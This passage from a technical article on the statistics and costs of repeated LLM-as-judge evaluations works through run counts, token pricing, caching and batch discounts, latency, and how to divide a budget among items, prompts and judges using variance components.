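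In Żatuchin's own data on brand recommendations, the number of runs needed depended heavily on the choice of items. Across 250 different questions put to three models, the variance between items was 0.414 and the noise variance was 0.080, so one run was enough for a reliability of 0.8. Across five versions of a single question about gifts, the noise variance was almost the same, at 0.082, but the variance between items was only 0.006, so the same rule gave 56 runs. Because that estimate came from only five versions, its 95% interval started at 19 runs and had no upper limit.

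An earlier version of *The Dice Roll Method* recommended fixed numbers of runs, such as 5 to 7 for exploratory work and 15 to 20 for rigorous work. Żatuchin withdrew these recommendations after finding that they were based on synthetic data, which the analysis program had substituted for the real data. The error did not affect the tests on outside data. Żatuchin runs a company that sells a product based on the method.

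A reliable average may still be too noisy for comparing two conditions. Żatuchin simulated one model answering one prompt under two conditions, where a run from the higher-scoring condition would beat a run from the lower-scoring one about 74% of the time. With five runs per condition, a standard rank test detected the difference in only 15% to 19% of simulations. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs per condition.

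## What each extra run costs

Companies that host language models charge by the token, with one price for the text a model reads (input) and a higher price for the text it writes (output). The cost of an evaluation is

cost = items × runs × judges × prompts × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price),

where the token counts are averages for one call. If the judges have different prices, each needs its own sum. Showing every pair of responses in both orders doubles the number of calls, and so does adding a second version of the instructions.

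### A worked bill

Suppose a judge scores 500 items, and each call uses 1,500 input tokens for the instructions, question and response, and 300 output tokens for a short explanation and verdict. One run then uses 0.9 million tokens, 11 runs use 9.9 million and 50 runs use 45 million.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna is a cheap choice of judge, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Anthropic's most capable generally available model costs $8 and $40 for the same amounts, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives those same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for the mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol.

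| Runs | Tokens | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 million | $0.15 | $3 | $12 |
| 3 | 2.7 million | $0.45 | $9 | $36 |
| 11 | 9.9 million | $1.65 | $33 | $132 |
| 50 | 45 million | $7.50 | $150 | $600 |

Cost is hardly a reason to limit the number of runs with Luna in an evaluation of this size. The 1,700 runs needed to settle one item split 52 to 48 would cost about 50 cents. The same runs would cost $41 with Fable, and 500 such items would cost more than $20,000.

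One Fable run costs as much as 80 Luna runs, but extra runs only measure Luna's preferences more precisely, and those often differed from human voters'.

Actual bills for cheap judges are similar. Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $1.80 for 5,003 judgments by the older GPT-5.6 Luna, or 0.04 cents each. The same judgments cost about $4 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $20 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, although all three models come from their makers' lower-priced tiers.

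Dollar figures go out of date quickly. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, records an 80% cut in the price of GPT-5.6 Luna on July 30, 2026. Before the cut, one run of the 500-item example with that model cost $1.65. Less than two months later, $1.65 covered 11 runs with GPT-6 Luna. Token counts stay useful longer because anyone can multiply them by the latest prices.

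### Long agent transcripts

A judge that assesses an AI agent may have to read a full record of the agent's actions. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard on 305 tasks, with an average of nine subgoals each. The judge received the full record of each attempt, including a screenshot of every step. For each step, it decided which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the agent had made progress on it or completed it.

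The average prompt had 144,566 tokens, nearly 100 times as many as in the example above. A single run of GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest reasoning setting over the 305 tasks used about 48 million tokens, more than 50 runs of the smaller evaluation combined. The team put that run's cost at $249.60, so 11 runs would cost about $2,750 and 50 about $12,500. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 50 runs would cost about $770.

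Very long prompts can also cost more per token. For *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI charges twice as much for input and 1.5 times as much for output on the whole request once the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. At the base price of $10 per million input tokens, 270,000 input tokens cost $2.70 and 280,000 cost $5.60. Trimming a few screenshots from a long record could therefore save more than skipping a repeat. The OSWorld-Pro estimate applied the lowest price tier to every task, so it would be too low if the longest records exceeded a threshold like this.

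Long records are also harder to judge. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the records of AI research agents and checked whether judges scored the original version higher. The best judge did so for only 45.7% of reasoning errors and 54.5% of tool-use errors. Judges were most accurate in expensive settings, where they compared both versions directly and wrote out their reasoning.

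With a scoring guide, GPT-5.4 also detected more reasoning errors when it judged one step at a time (55.7%) than when it judged whole records (37.1%). *Time to REFLECT* doesn't compare these changes with repeated runs, but gains of 18 points are far larger than voting usually produces. In practice, nobody knows in advance which step contains the error, so a judge would have to check every step, which takes many more calls.

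### Reasoning and explanations

Tokens that a model uses for reasoning are billed as output, even if the user never sees them. If the judge in the 500-item example used 3,000 tokens to reason before its 300-token reply, one Fable run would cost $72 instead of $12. Eleven runs would cost $792.

Reasoning raises the cost by a smaller percentage when the input is long. The table shows four of the judge settings in OSWorld-Pro. The last column gives the judge's average macro-F1, which measures agreement with human labels on a scale from 0 to 100 and weights "yes" and "no" labels equally.

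| Judge and reasoning setting | Output tokens per task | Cost of one run | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, none | 2,069 | $188.99 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 12,004 | $249.60 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | 1,932 | $9.53 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum | 18,111 | $15.45 | 75.7 |

Maximum reasoning added 32% to Sol's bill and 62% to Luna's, while a second run without reasoning would have doubled either bill. The team didn't test voting, so it's uncertain which is the better use of money, but anyone judging long records should probably try a higher reasoning setting before paying for repeats. A small increase may not help, since GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model in the series, scored 77.2 with no reasoning and 75.6 with a little.

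Having the judge return only a label, without an explanation, would cut the bill nearly in half at Fable's prices, because the 300 output tokens in the example cost as much as the 1,500 input tokens. Yorke's judge was also more consistent without written reasoning, although it declared more ties. Norman and colleagues left output prices out of their comparison of 21 judges because the verdicts were short and input made up most of the cost. Those judges' input prices ranged from $0.15 to $5 per million tokens in April 2026.

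### Discounts for waiting

Repeated judging rarely needs an immediate answer, so it suits batch processing, in which the user submits many requests together and accepts a delay for a lower price. OpenAI has offered GPT-6 Astra in batches at half the standard rate, and Anthropic has offered the same discount on both input and output. eesel AI's *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* gives a maximum wait of 24 hours and a limit of 100,000 requests or 256 megabytes per batch. The 25,000 requests in the 50-run example would fit under the request limit. At half price, 11 Fable runs would cost $66 and 50 would cost $300.

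For several newer models, OpenAI discounts background requests by 30% if it can take up to two hours to complete them and by 40% if it can take up to eight. Eleven runs with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $132 at the standard rate, $92 with the two-hour window and $79 with the eight-hour one.

### Discounts for repeated text

Repeated runs all send the same prompt. With prompt caching, the provider stores its processed version of that prompt and charges much less to reuse it. The evaluator still generates a new verdict on each run instead of returning a stored reply.

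The first call usually costs more, because the provider charges extra to store the text. Anthropic has charged 1.25 times the normal input price to store it for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. Reading stored text with Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens, one-fortieth of the normal $8. If the 1.25 multiplier applies to Fable, the input for 11 runs of the example costs $9 instead of $66. The output still costs $66, so the total falls from $132 to $75.

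Caching saves more on agent transcripts, where most of the bill is input. GPT-5.6 Sol's cached input cost $0.40 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price. If caching had covered the full prompts in OSWorld-Pro, the first run with maximum reasoning would have cost about $294 and each later run about $91, instead of $250 per run. All 11 runs would have cost about $1,200 instead of $2,750.

A prompt may be too short to qualify for these savings, and eesel AI warns that the provider can then charge the normal price without reporting an error. A team can catch this by checking the number of cached tokens reported with each reply. The runs also have to take place before the stored text expires, so a team that spreads a pilot over several days to detect changes in the model will lose most of the discount.

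### Energy

Energy use also grows in proportion to the number of calls. If an average call uses one watt-hour, one run of the 500-item example uses 0.5 kilowatt-hours, 11 runs use 5.5 and 50 runs use 25. The energy per call depends on the model, the hardware and the number of tokens. An average measured on chat prompts is therefore a poor estimate for a judge that reads a 145,000-token transcript or reasons at length before giving a one-word verdict. The figure also depends on whether it includes cooling, idle machines and the rest of the data center, or only the chips that run the model.

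The price of a run is a poor measure of the energy it uses. OpenAI's 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't imply that each call now uses 80% less electricity, and a batch discount doesn't halve the computation. Prompt caching avoids some computation, but the discount may be larger or smaller than the energy saved.

### Waiting time

Runs that don't depend on one another can take place at the same time. If a call typically takes four seconds, 11 parallel runs usually take a little longer, because they finish only when the slowest one does and a larger group is more likely to include a slow call. If 5% of calls take longer than ten seconds, there is a 43% chance that at least one of 11 will.

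Parallel runs stop saving time when the provider limits how many requests a customer can send. Rao and Callison-Burch were limited to ten requests a second when they used Perplexity's Decider, a model that chooses among permitted answers without writing any text. That limit accounted for most of the total time. At that rate, the 500-item example takes at least 50 seconds for one run, 9 minutes for 11 runs and 42 minutes for 50.

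Ordinary judges are slower. For the same 5,003 judgments, GPT-5.6 Luna took 859 seconds, Gemini 3.8 Flash took 950 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 6,298. On most benchmarks, 16 to 32 requests were in progress at once, so a single request to Luna or Gemini probably took a few seconds. The next table shows how long the 500-item example would take at the overall speeds of Luna, the fastest, and DeepSeek, the slowest.

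| Runs | Calls | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 11 | 5,500 | 16 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| 50 | 25,000 | 72 minutes | 8.7 hours |

More requests in parallel would shorten these times, up to the provider's limit.

Waiting times add up when each run depends on an earlier result, as in methods that stop voting once one verdict is far enough ahead. Eleven four-second calls in sequence take 44 seconds. If each round runs as a daily batch, 11 dependent rounds could take 11 days, so a method that uses two or three larger rounds is more practical.

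The OSWorld-Pro team faced the same choice when it designed its judge. Its first design asked about each combination of step and subgoal separately, which took about 500 calls for an average task, though they could all run at once. A second design told the judge which subgoals the agent had pursued in earlier steps. This cut the number to about 55, but each call had to wait for the one before, so a task would take nearly four minutes at four seconds a call. The final design put the whole record into one call, which was so large that only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle it.

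Fable's fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much, so 11 runs of the example would cost $264 instead of $132. Fast mode makes sense when someone is waiting for a single verdict or when the runs have to follow one another. For independent runs, sending more requests at once saves time at no extra cost.

### What the next run buys

Without caching, every run costs the same, but each improves the result less than the one before. Halving the standard error of an average score takes four times as many runs. The table uses the 0.6-point standard deviation in Yagubyan's scores and the prices for 500 items.

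| Runs | Standard error of an item's average | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 points | $0.15 | $12 |
| 4 | 0.30 | $0.60 | $48 |
| 16 | 0.15 | $2.40 | $192 |
| 64 | 0.075 | $9.60 | $768 |

With Fable, the first halving costs $36, the second $144 and the third $576. The first is often worth paying for, but the third makes sense only if a difference of a tenth of a point would change a decision about an individual item.

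Votes follow a similar pattern. In Yagubyan's experiment, agreement with the majority was 86.6% for one run, 90% for three and 95% for eleven. At those rates, going from one run to three would bring 17 more of the 500 items into line with the majority, at $1.41 per additional item with Fable. Going from three to eleven would add 25 more, at $3.84 each. With Luna, the costs would be about 2 cents and 5 cents per additional item.

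Whether it is worth spending $3.84 on an item depends on how the judgment will be used. A wrong training label among thousands may do little harm, while a wrong safety flag may take someone an hour to review. On items where the judge is usually wrong, paying for more runs makes the result worse.

### Judging again or generating again

Judging a short text response costs about as much as writing one. At Fable's prices, reading a 200-token question and writing a 500-token answer costs about 2.2 cents, compared with 2.4 cents for each judgment in the example. The comparison is different for agents because they work through dozens of steps and often reread their earlier work. The next table compares the cost of one attempt at an average OSWorld-Pro task with the 82 cents that judging one with GPT-5.6 Sol cost.

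| Agent | One attempt | Judgments for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9.56 | 11.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $3.36 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.51 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | $0.15 | 0.2 |

The comparison is approximate because agents that take more steps leave longer records to judge. Prompt caching also lowered the price of the attempts, but not the price of judging them.

Repeated judging adds fairly little to the cost of evaluating an expensive agent. One attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol with a single judgment costs $10.38. Four more judgments of the same attempt raise the total to $13.65, while four more attempts, each judged once, raise it to about $52. For Qwen 3.8 27B, by contrast, a new attempt costs less than a fifth as much as a judgment.

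The cheaper option may not answer the user's question, because only new attempts show how much the agent's performance varies. (How to split a fixed budget between them depends on the size of each source of variation.)

New test material can be expensive even when judging is cheap. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested how judges react to changes such as paraphrasing and extra blank lines. They used only 10 to 16 samples from each benchmark to limit the cost of producing altered samples and the work of reviewing them by hand. Their figures for cost per point of accuracy imply that running each judge cost about $2 or less per benchmark. Repeats would therefore have been affordable, but the number of samples limited the results. If a judge passes 7 of 10, its true pass rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

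### One run in OSWorld-Pro

In early experiments, the OSWorld-Pro team ran its judge three times and found that the average macro-F1 differed by at most 0.6%. To save money, it then ran each judge only once. The comparison covered 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting and cost about $1,990 in total. Three runs of each would have cost about $4,000 more.

This decision was reasonable for most of the comparison. At maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.0 and Luna 75.7, a gap about ten times as large as the variation between runs. Sol's top settings were much closer together, with 81.5 for high reasoning and 82.0 for both settings above it, so a rerun could have changed their order.

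The three runs provide less evidence about individual verdicts than about the average label. The average covers tens of thousands of labels, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did in Yorke's experiment. The main benchmark result depends on individual verdicts because an agent passes a task only if the judge finds that it completed every feasible subgoal. If 1% of subgoal verdicts changed independently between runs, about 9% of tasks would contain at least one changed verdict, though not every change would alter whether the agent passed.

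Such changes could reorder the leading agents. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 77.7% of tasks, Opus 4.7 76.7%, Claude Sonnet 5 76.4%, Opus 5 75.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 74.8%. One percentage point is about three tasks. Judging all five agents' attempts a second time would cost about $1,250 and show whether the judge's inconsistency alone could change their order. Running the five agents again would cost about $7,900, not including judging.

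## Dividing a fixed budget among items, repeats, prompts and judges

With a fixed budget, money spent on a repeat can't go to a new item, a second wording of the instructions or a different judge. Each makes an average score more precise, but by a different amount and at a different cost. The choice between items and repeats is the simplest, and it has an exact answer.

### Items or repeats

Let B be the variance between items (the variance of their long-run average scores) and W the variance between runs on the same item. If n items get k runs each, the variance of the overall average is

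(B + W/k) / n.

Suppose an item costs c before anyone judges it, and each judgment costs j. The total per item is c + kj, so a budget of T pays for T / (c + kj) items. Substituting this for n gives a variance of

(Bc + Wj + Bjk + Wc/k) / T.

Only two of these terms depend on the number of runs. Bjk rises with k because repeats use up money for items, and Wc/k falls because repeats average out noise. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

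k = √( (W/B) × (c/j) ).

If new items cost nothing beyond the judging, c is zero and one run per item gives the lowest variance, however noisy the judge. A call on a new item averages out run noise as well as a repeat does, and it also reduces the error from the choice of items.

Repeats become worthwhile when items are expensive. If W/B is 0.8 and an item costs as much as 20 judgments, the best number of runs is √(0.8 × 20), or 4. The table shows what a budget worth 2,400 judgments would buy in that case, with B set to 1.

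| Runs per item | Items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 109 | 0.113 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.116 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.132 |

Using two to ten runs gives a result within about 6% of the best, so rough estimates of W/B and c/j are good enough. Because the number of runs must be whole, a second run is worthwhile only if (W/B) × (c/j) is more than 2, a third only if it is more than 6, and a fourth only if it is more than 12.

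A pilot's intraclass correlation (ICC) also gives W/B, which equals (1 − ICC) / ICC. The example's W/B of 0.8 corresponds to an ICC of 0.56, close to the 0.575 that Yagubyan found for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's ICC of 0.774 gives a W/B of only 0.29.

### What counts as an expensive item

For a fixed set of agent tasks, the same formula can be used to divide the budget between new attempts and repeat judgments of each attempt. B is then the variance between attempts at the same task. In OSWorld-Pro, an attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol cost as much as 11.7 judgments, so a second judgment of each attempt would be worth its cost if W were more than 17% of B. An attempt by Qwen 3.8 27B cost less than a fifth as much as a judgment, so W would have to be about 11 times B for a second judgment to be worth its cost.

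Prompt caching raises c/j because it makes repeats cheaper than first judgments. With caching, each later run of the OSWorld-Pro judge would have cost $91, and the first run would have cost $203 more than that. The extra $203 counts as part of the cost of the items. Even if the agents' records had been free, c/j would have been 2.2, and a second run would have been worth its cost once W exceeded about 0.9 times B.

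Human labels make the ratio much higher. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts the cost of a human judgment at $5 and a language model's at a cent or less. If a team is measuring how well its judge agrees with people, every item needs a human label, which costs at least as much as 500 model judgments. With a ratio of 500 and W/B at 0.8, the formula gives 20 runs.

Many teams have more stored responses than they can afford to judge. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) works through a pass-or-fail example about rerunning the tested model, and the same arithmetic applies to rerunning a judge. If the items' chances of passing are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average variance between runs on the same item is twice the variance between items. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the variance of the average score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more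 than two-thirds. Judging twice as many items once each would cut it by half, for the same cost as two runs per item.

Research on human raters mostly supports dividing a fixed number of ratings among more items rather than rating each item more times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating per document gave consistently more stable results than two ratings on half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports a counterexample, in which as many as 100 ratings per item made comparisons between models more reproducible than fewer ratings on more items.

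The difference probably comes from what the researchers calculated from the ratings. The formula applies to averages, whereas *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) recommends more ratings per item together with metrics that depend on how the ratings are distributed. Measuring how raters split on an item requires several ratings of that item, whatever new items cost.

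### Comparing two systems on the same items

When two systems are scored on the same items, hard items lower both scores, so much of the variation between items cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. B is then the variance of that difference across items, which can be far smaller than the variance of either system's scores.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared W with B for randomness in the tested models' answers. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from that randomness, which makes W more than four times B. For two versions of a model in training, tested on software problems, the first was about a sixth of the second, so W was roughly 36 times B.

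If new questions are free, they still reduce the variance more than repeats do, but at ratios this large the difference is small. With W at 36 times B, running half as many questions twice each raises the variance by only 3%. Most benchmarks have a fixed set of questions, however, and once a team has used them all, averaging repeated answers can help a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that averaging lowers the smallest detectable difference between typical pairs of models from 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Averaging a judge's repeated scores would help as much only if the judge's noise were equally large compared with B.

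### The error formula with prompts and judges

A design study extends this calculation to prompts and judges. It uses estimates of how much of the total variation comes from each source, called variance components. The estimates come from a pilot in which every judge scores every item under every prompt, preferably more than once. The method comes from educational testing, where it is called generalizability theory. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied it to 120 essays scored by two people and seven now-outdated language models.

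*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a formula for the variance of an overall average. With the temperature fixed and its terms omitted, the variance for n items, p prompts, m judges and k runs is the sum of the terms in this table.

| Term | Source of the variation | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| V(item) / n | Some items deserve higher scores | Items |
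| V(prompt) / p | Some wordings produce higher scores | Prompts |
| V(judge) / m | Some judges are more lenient | Judges |
| V(item × prompt) / np | A wording favors certain items | Items, prompts |
| V(item × judge) / nm | A judge favors certain items | Items, judges |
| V(prompt × judge) / pm | A wording affects judges differently | Prompts, judges |
| V(rest) / npm | Other combinations of the three | Items, prompts, judges |
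| V(run) / npmk | Identical calls give different scores | Items, prompts, judges, runs |

Adding repeats reduces only the last term, which also shrinks with more items, prompts or judges. If one judge scores 500 items under one prompt, the run variance is already divided by 500, but the variance between judges is not reduced. The Spearman-Brown formula covers the case in which run noise is the only source of error.

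More items don't reduce the prompt and judge terms either. In a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, Messing calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the average over three judges and five prompts only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed them around the result for that one judge and prompt.

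### Five repeats or four different calls

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows the effect in a tutorial with simulated data. In it, 120 learners of English write to a professor to ask for more time on an assignment. Three models score each message from 0 to 5 for appropriateness, using four wordings of the same scoring guide and five runs of each combination, which gives 7,200 scores. Kishore set the variances in advance, so the results illustrate the method but don't describe any real judge.

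If the aim is to rank the messages, a judge's general leniency doesn't matter, because it raises every score equally. The pilot estimated the four remaining sources of error as follows, on a scale where the real differences between messages have a variance of 1.089.

| Source of error | Variance |
|---|---|
| Models favor different messages | 0.154 |
| Identical calls differ | 0.108 |
| Particular model and prompt combinations favor different messages | 0.072 |
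| Prompts favor different messages | 0.052 |

For a single call, these add up to 0.386, so the reliability is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386), or .74. Five runs of the same setup reduce the run noise from 0.108 to 0.022 but leave the other three terms unchanged, so reliability rises only to .78. Unlimited runs would raise it only to .80.

Four calls spread over two prompts and two models do much better, with a total error of 0.148 and a reliability of .88, because they halve the prompt and model terms and divide the other two terms by four. The next table gives Kishore's results for other designs.

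| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per message | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | .84 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | .87 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 |
| 2 × 3 × 1 | 6 | .91 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | .94 |

Three models with one prompt give a smaller error than one model with four prompts, even though they take fewer calls, because differences between models are the largest source of error in this example. With other variances, the ranking could change.

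Krippendorff's alpha across the five runs was between .91 and .94 for every combination of prompt and model, so a team that had rerun only one setup would have greatly overestimated how reliable its scores were. If a model favors certain messages, it favors them on every run, and rerunning it can't show whether those messages are actually better.

A design study also cannot detect a bias that all the models share. Kishore made every simulated model reward long messages more than the human raters did. The calculation counted the effect of length as a real difference between messages, so the bias raised the reliability estimate.

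### Safety ratings with three judges

Messing applied the method to real judges on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, which also funded the research. Three judges decided whether 141 responses from four models were safe. They rated 94% of the responses safe and disagreed mostly on borderline cases, such as whether a refusal was adequate.

Differences between the judges' overall pass rates accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% from prompts affecting the judges differently. Differences between responses within a hazard category, such as hate speech or self-harm, contributed 20.8%. Variation between repeated runs was large for individual responses but accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average.

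Messing then projected the standard error of 360 possible designs. Compared with one judge, one prompt and one run, three judges with three prompts each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight runs, would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Some of that 5% would come from the two additional prompts, so the repeated runs would contribute even less.

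A team that can't spend nine times as much could still reduce the standard error by 9% on the same budget by using fewer items and more judges.

Spreading calls across judges and prompts can also bring verdicts closer to human ones. Messing averaged results from three judges and five prompts on 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons. When the judges scored each answer from 1 to 5, agreement with the human vote rose from 67.0% for a single judge to 72.5%. When they chose between the answers directly, it rose from 68.3% to 69.6%. The 5.5-point gain from scoring is larger than most of those Peng and colleagues found from repeated votes. But it took 15 calls per comparison, and Messing didn't test 15 repeats of one setup.

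### The ceiling with one judge

For benchmarks that rank systems, Anand calculated the most that a single judge can achieve. The study covered 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each. The error in a system's average score is

V(system × item)/n + V(system × judge)/m + V(system × item × judge)/nm + V(run)/nmk.

With one judge and unlimited items, every term disappears except V(system × judge), the extent to which judges favor different systems. Reliability can therefore never exceed

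V(system) / (V(system) + V(system × judge)).

For MT-Bench, scored from 0 to 5, this ceiling was 0.600 with Anand's full panel of nine judges. Three of the nine were included to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a second copy of another judge, reached through a different provider. With only the six current models, the ceiling was 0.798. The ceiling can therefore be interpreted only if the researcher says which judges could have done the scoring.

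The minimum detectable difference is the smallest gap between two systems that an evaluation can distinguish from noise. It can be calculated from the same variances as 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). Anand reports a value of 0.63 points for MT-Bench with 30 items, one judge and one run. The other rows below are calculated from the published variances for the nine-judge panel, and each uses 150 calls per system.

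| Items | Judges | Runs | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 points |
| 30 | 1 | 5 | 0.61 |
| 150 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 0.37 |

Five repeats barely help here, and even unlimited repeats would leave the difference at about 0.61. Anand looked for the best way to divide several budgets on MT-Bench and on a set of specially selected items, and running each judge once per item was best every time. With 120 calls per system on MT-Bench, the best design was 30 items and four judges. With 1,080 calls, it was 108 items and ten judges.

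The scoring instructions also affect the ceiling. Replacing Anand's general instructions with MT-Bench's own template, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data from eight judges.

The ceiling rose to 0.986 when four judges compared each system's answers directly with those of GPT-4o mini, in both orders. The estimate rests on only 11 systems, but the lower end of its interval, 0.934, is well above the MT-Bench ceilings for separate scores. Judges apparently agree much more on which systems are stronger when they choose between two answers than when they score each one separately.

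Pairwise judging has its own large bias, however. Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first.

The ceiling is also high partly because the systems differed so much, with win rates from 10% to 87%. Similar systems are still hard to tell apart. With 500 items judged in both orders, Anand puts the minimum detectable difference at 10.1 percentage points for one judge and 7.5 for two. Even with unlimited items, it would be about 9 points for one judge. Ayyagari's three-point threshold for Arena-Hard is lower partly because Ayyagari treats the judge as fixed, whereas Anand asks whether a different judge would reach the same conclusion.

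### Which judges to add

The design studies favor several judges, but *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that each item needs only one, the judge with the lowest product of price and run variance. Suppose one judge costs 1 cent per run and has a variance of 0.4, while another costs 4 cents and has a variance of 0.05. The products are 0.4 and 0.2, so the more expensive judge is better value. For 20 cents, the average of 20 runs of the cheaper judge has a variance of 0.02, while the average of five runs of the more expensive one has a variance of 0.01.

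The conclusions differ because Lee and colleagues assume that every judge would give the same average score after enough runs. Under that assumption, judges differ only in noise and price, so a second judge adds nothing. The assumption may be reasonable after calibration, but it is clearly false for the judges in Messing's and Anand's data.

Adding judges has limits too, because they often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes as

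m / (1 + (m − 1)φ),

where m is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. By the same formula, three judges are worth 1.68 and five are worth 1.95, and no number of judges can exceed 2.6.

The full panel was right on 72.0% of the items in that dataset and the best single judge on 71.8%. On the two other datasets of this kind, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A team with enough human labels to identify the best judge may do better using that judge than a panel vote. Without such labels, a panel at least avoids relying on a single bad judge.

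Larger panels do better in Anand's calculations because these measure whether a different set of judges would give the same result, which isn't affected by errors that all the judges share. Kohli measured agreement with people, which shared errors do reduce, and found that most of the benefit comes from the first few judges.

Using the same model through two providers is not a useful way to add a second judge. Anand found that disagreement due to the provider was only 1.4% to 5.0% as large as disagreement between different current models. Five openly available models disagreed about twice as much across families as within them, after adjustment for how they used the scale. A second judge from another company is therefore usually a better choice than a smaller version of the first.

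### Why the pilot still needs two runs

Even if one run per item is best for the full evaluation, the pilot needs at least two to separate run noise from a judge's consistent error on a particular response. A single-run pilot can still help choose the numbers of items and judges, since both sources of error shrink in the same way as those numbers rise. But it can't show how much repeats would reduce the error.

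Run noise can also look like an effect of the prompt. Feng and colleagues checked for this by giving different labels to identical prompts, so the true effect of the prompt was zero. With two runs per condition, the usual calculation still gave an effect of 0.041 for Qwen. A correction that uses the agreement between separate runs brought the estimate to −0.005. In a comparison of real prompts, the same correction reversed which of two judges appeared more sensitive to wording. Qwen's estimate fell from 0.025 to 0.005, while Gemma 3's fell only from 0.019 to 0.018.

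The repeats don't have to cover every item. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated attempts by a tested model on 880 coding tasks, and its reasoning also applies to a judge that chooses between two verdicts. The goal is to estimate the average over five planned runs of every task. If all five runs of each task would agree, one run per task gives the exact answer. But one run can't show whether the other four would agree, so a valid interval has to stay wide.

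Cheng and colleagues therefore repeat a random quarter of the tasks, 220 of the 880. By their formulas, one run per task gives a 95% margin of about ±4.6 percentage points. If all 220 repeated pairs agree, the margin falls to about ±1 point, for 25% more calls. These margins cover only the uncertainty about other runs on the same tasks, and new tasks would add more. In tests with real results, where some pairs disagreed, a refined version of the method used the same number of calls as random sampling of runs and gave narrower intervals for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.

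A judge pilot with 30 items, three prompts, three judges and two runs of each combination takes 540 calls. At the prices in the 500-item example, the pilot would cost about 16 cents if every judge were priced like GPT-6 Luna and about $13 if every judge were priced like Claude Fable 5.2.

A pilot of this size can show which source of error is largest, but it can't measure the differences between judges precisely. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance in leniency among three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends six to ten prompt wordings for a steadier estimate of the prompt variance. Judges are harder to add, so a team may have to limit its conclusions to the judges it used.

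### When repeats deserve the money

Repeats are most useful when the verdict on a particular item matters, as with a safety flag or a disputed grade. Adding new items doesn't make that verdict more reliable. A second judge may still help more than a second run, because it can reveal that the first judge's opinion is unusual. Repeats are the right choice for finding out what the first judge would usually decide.

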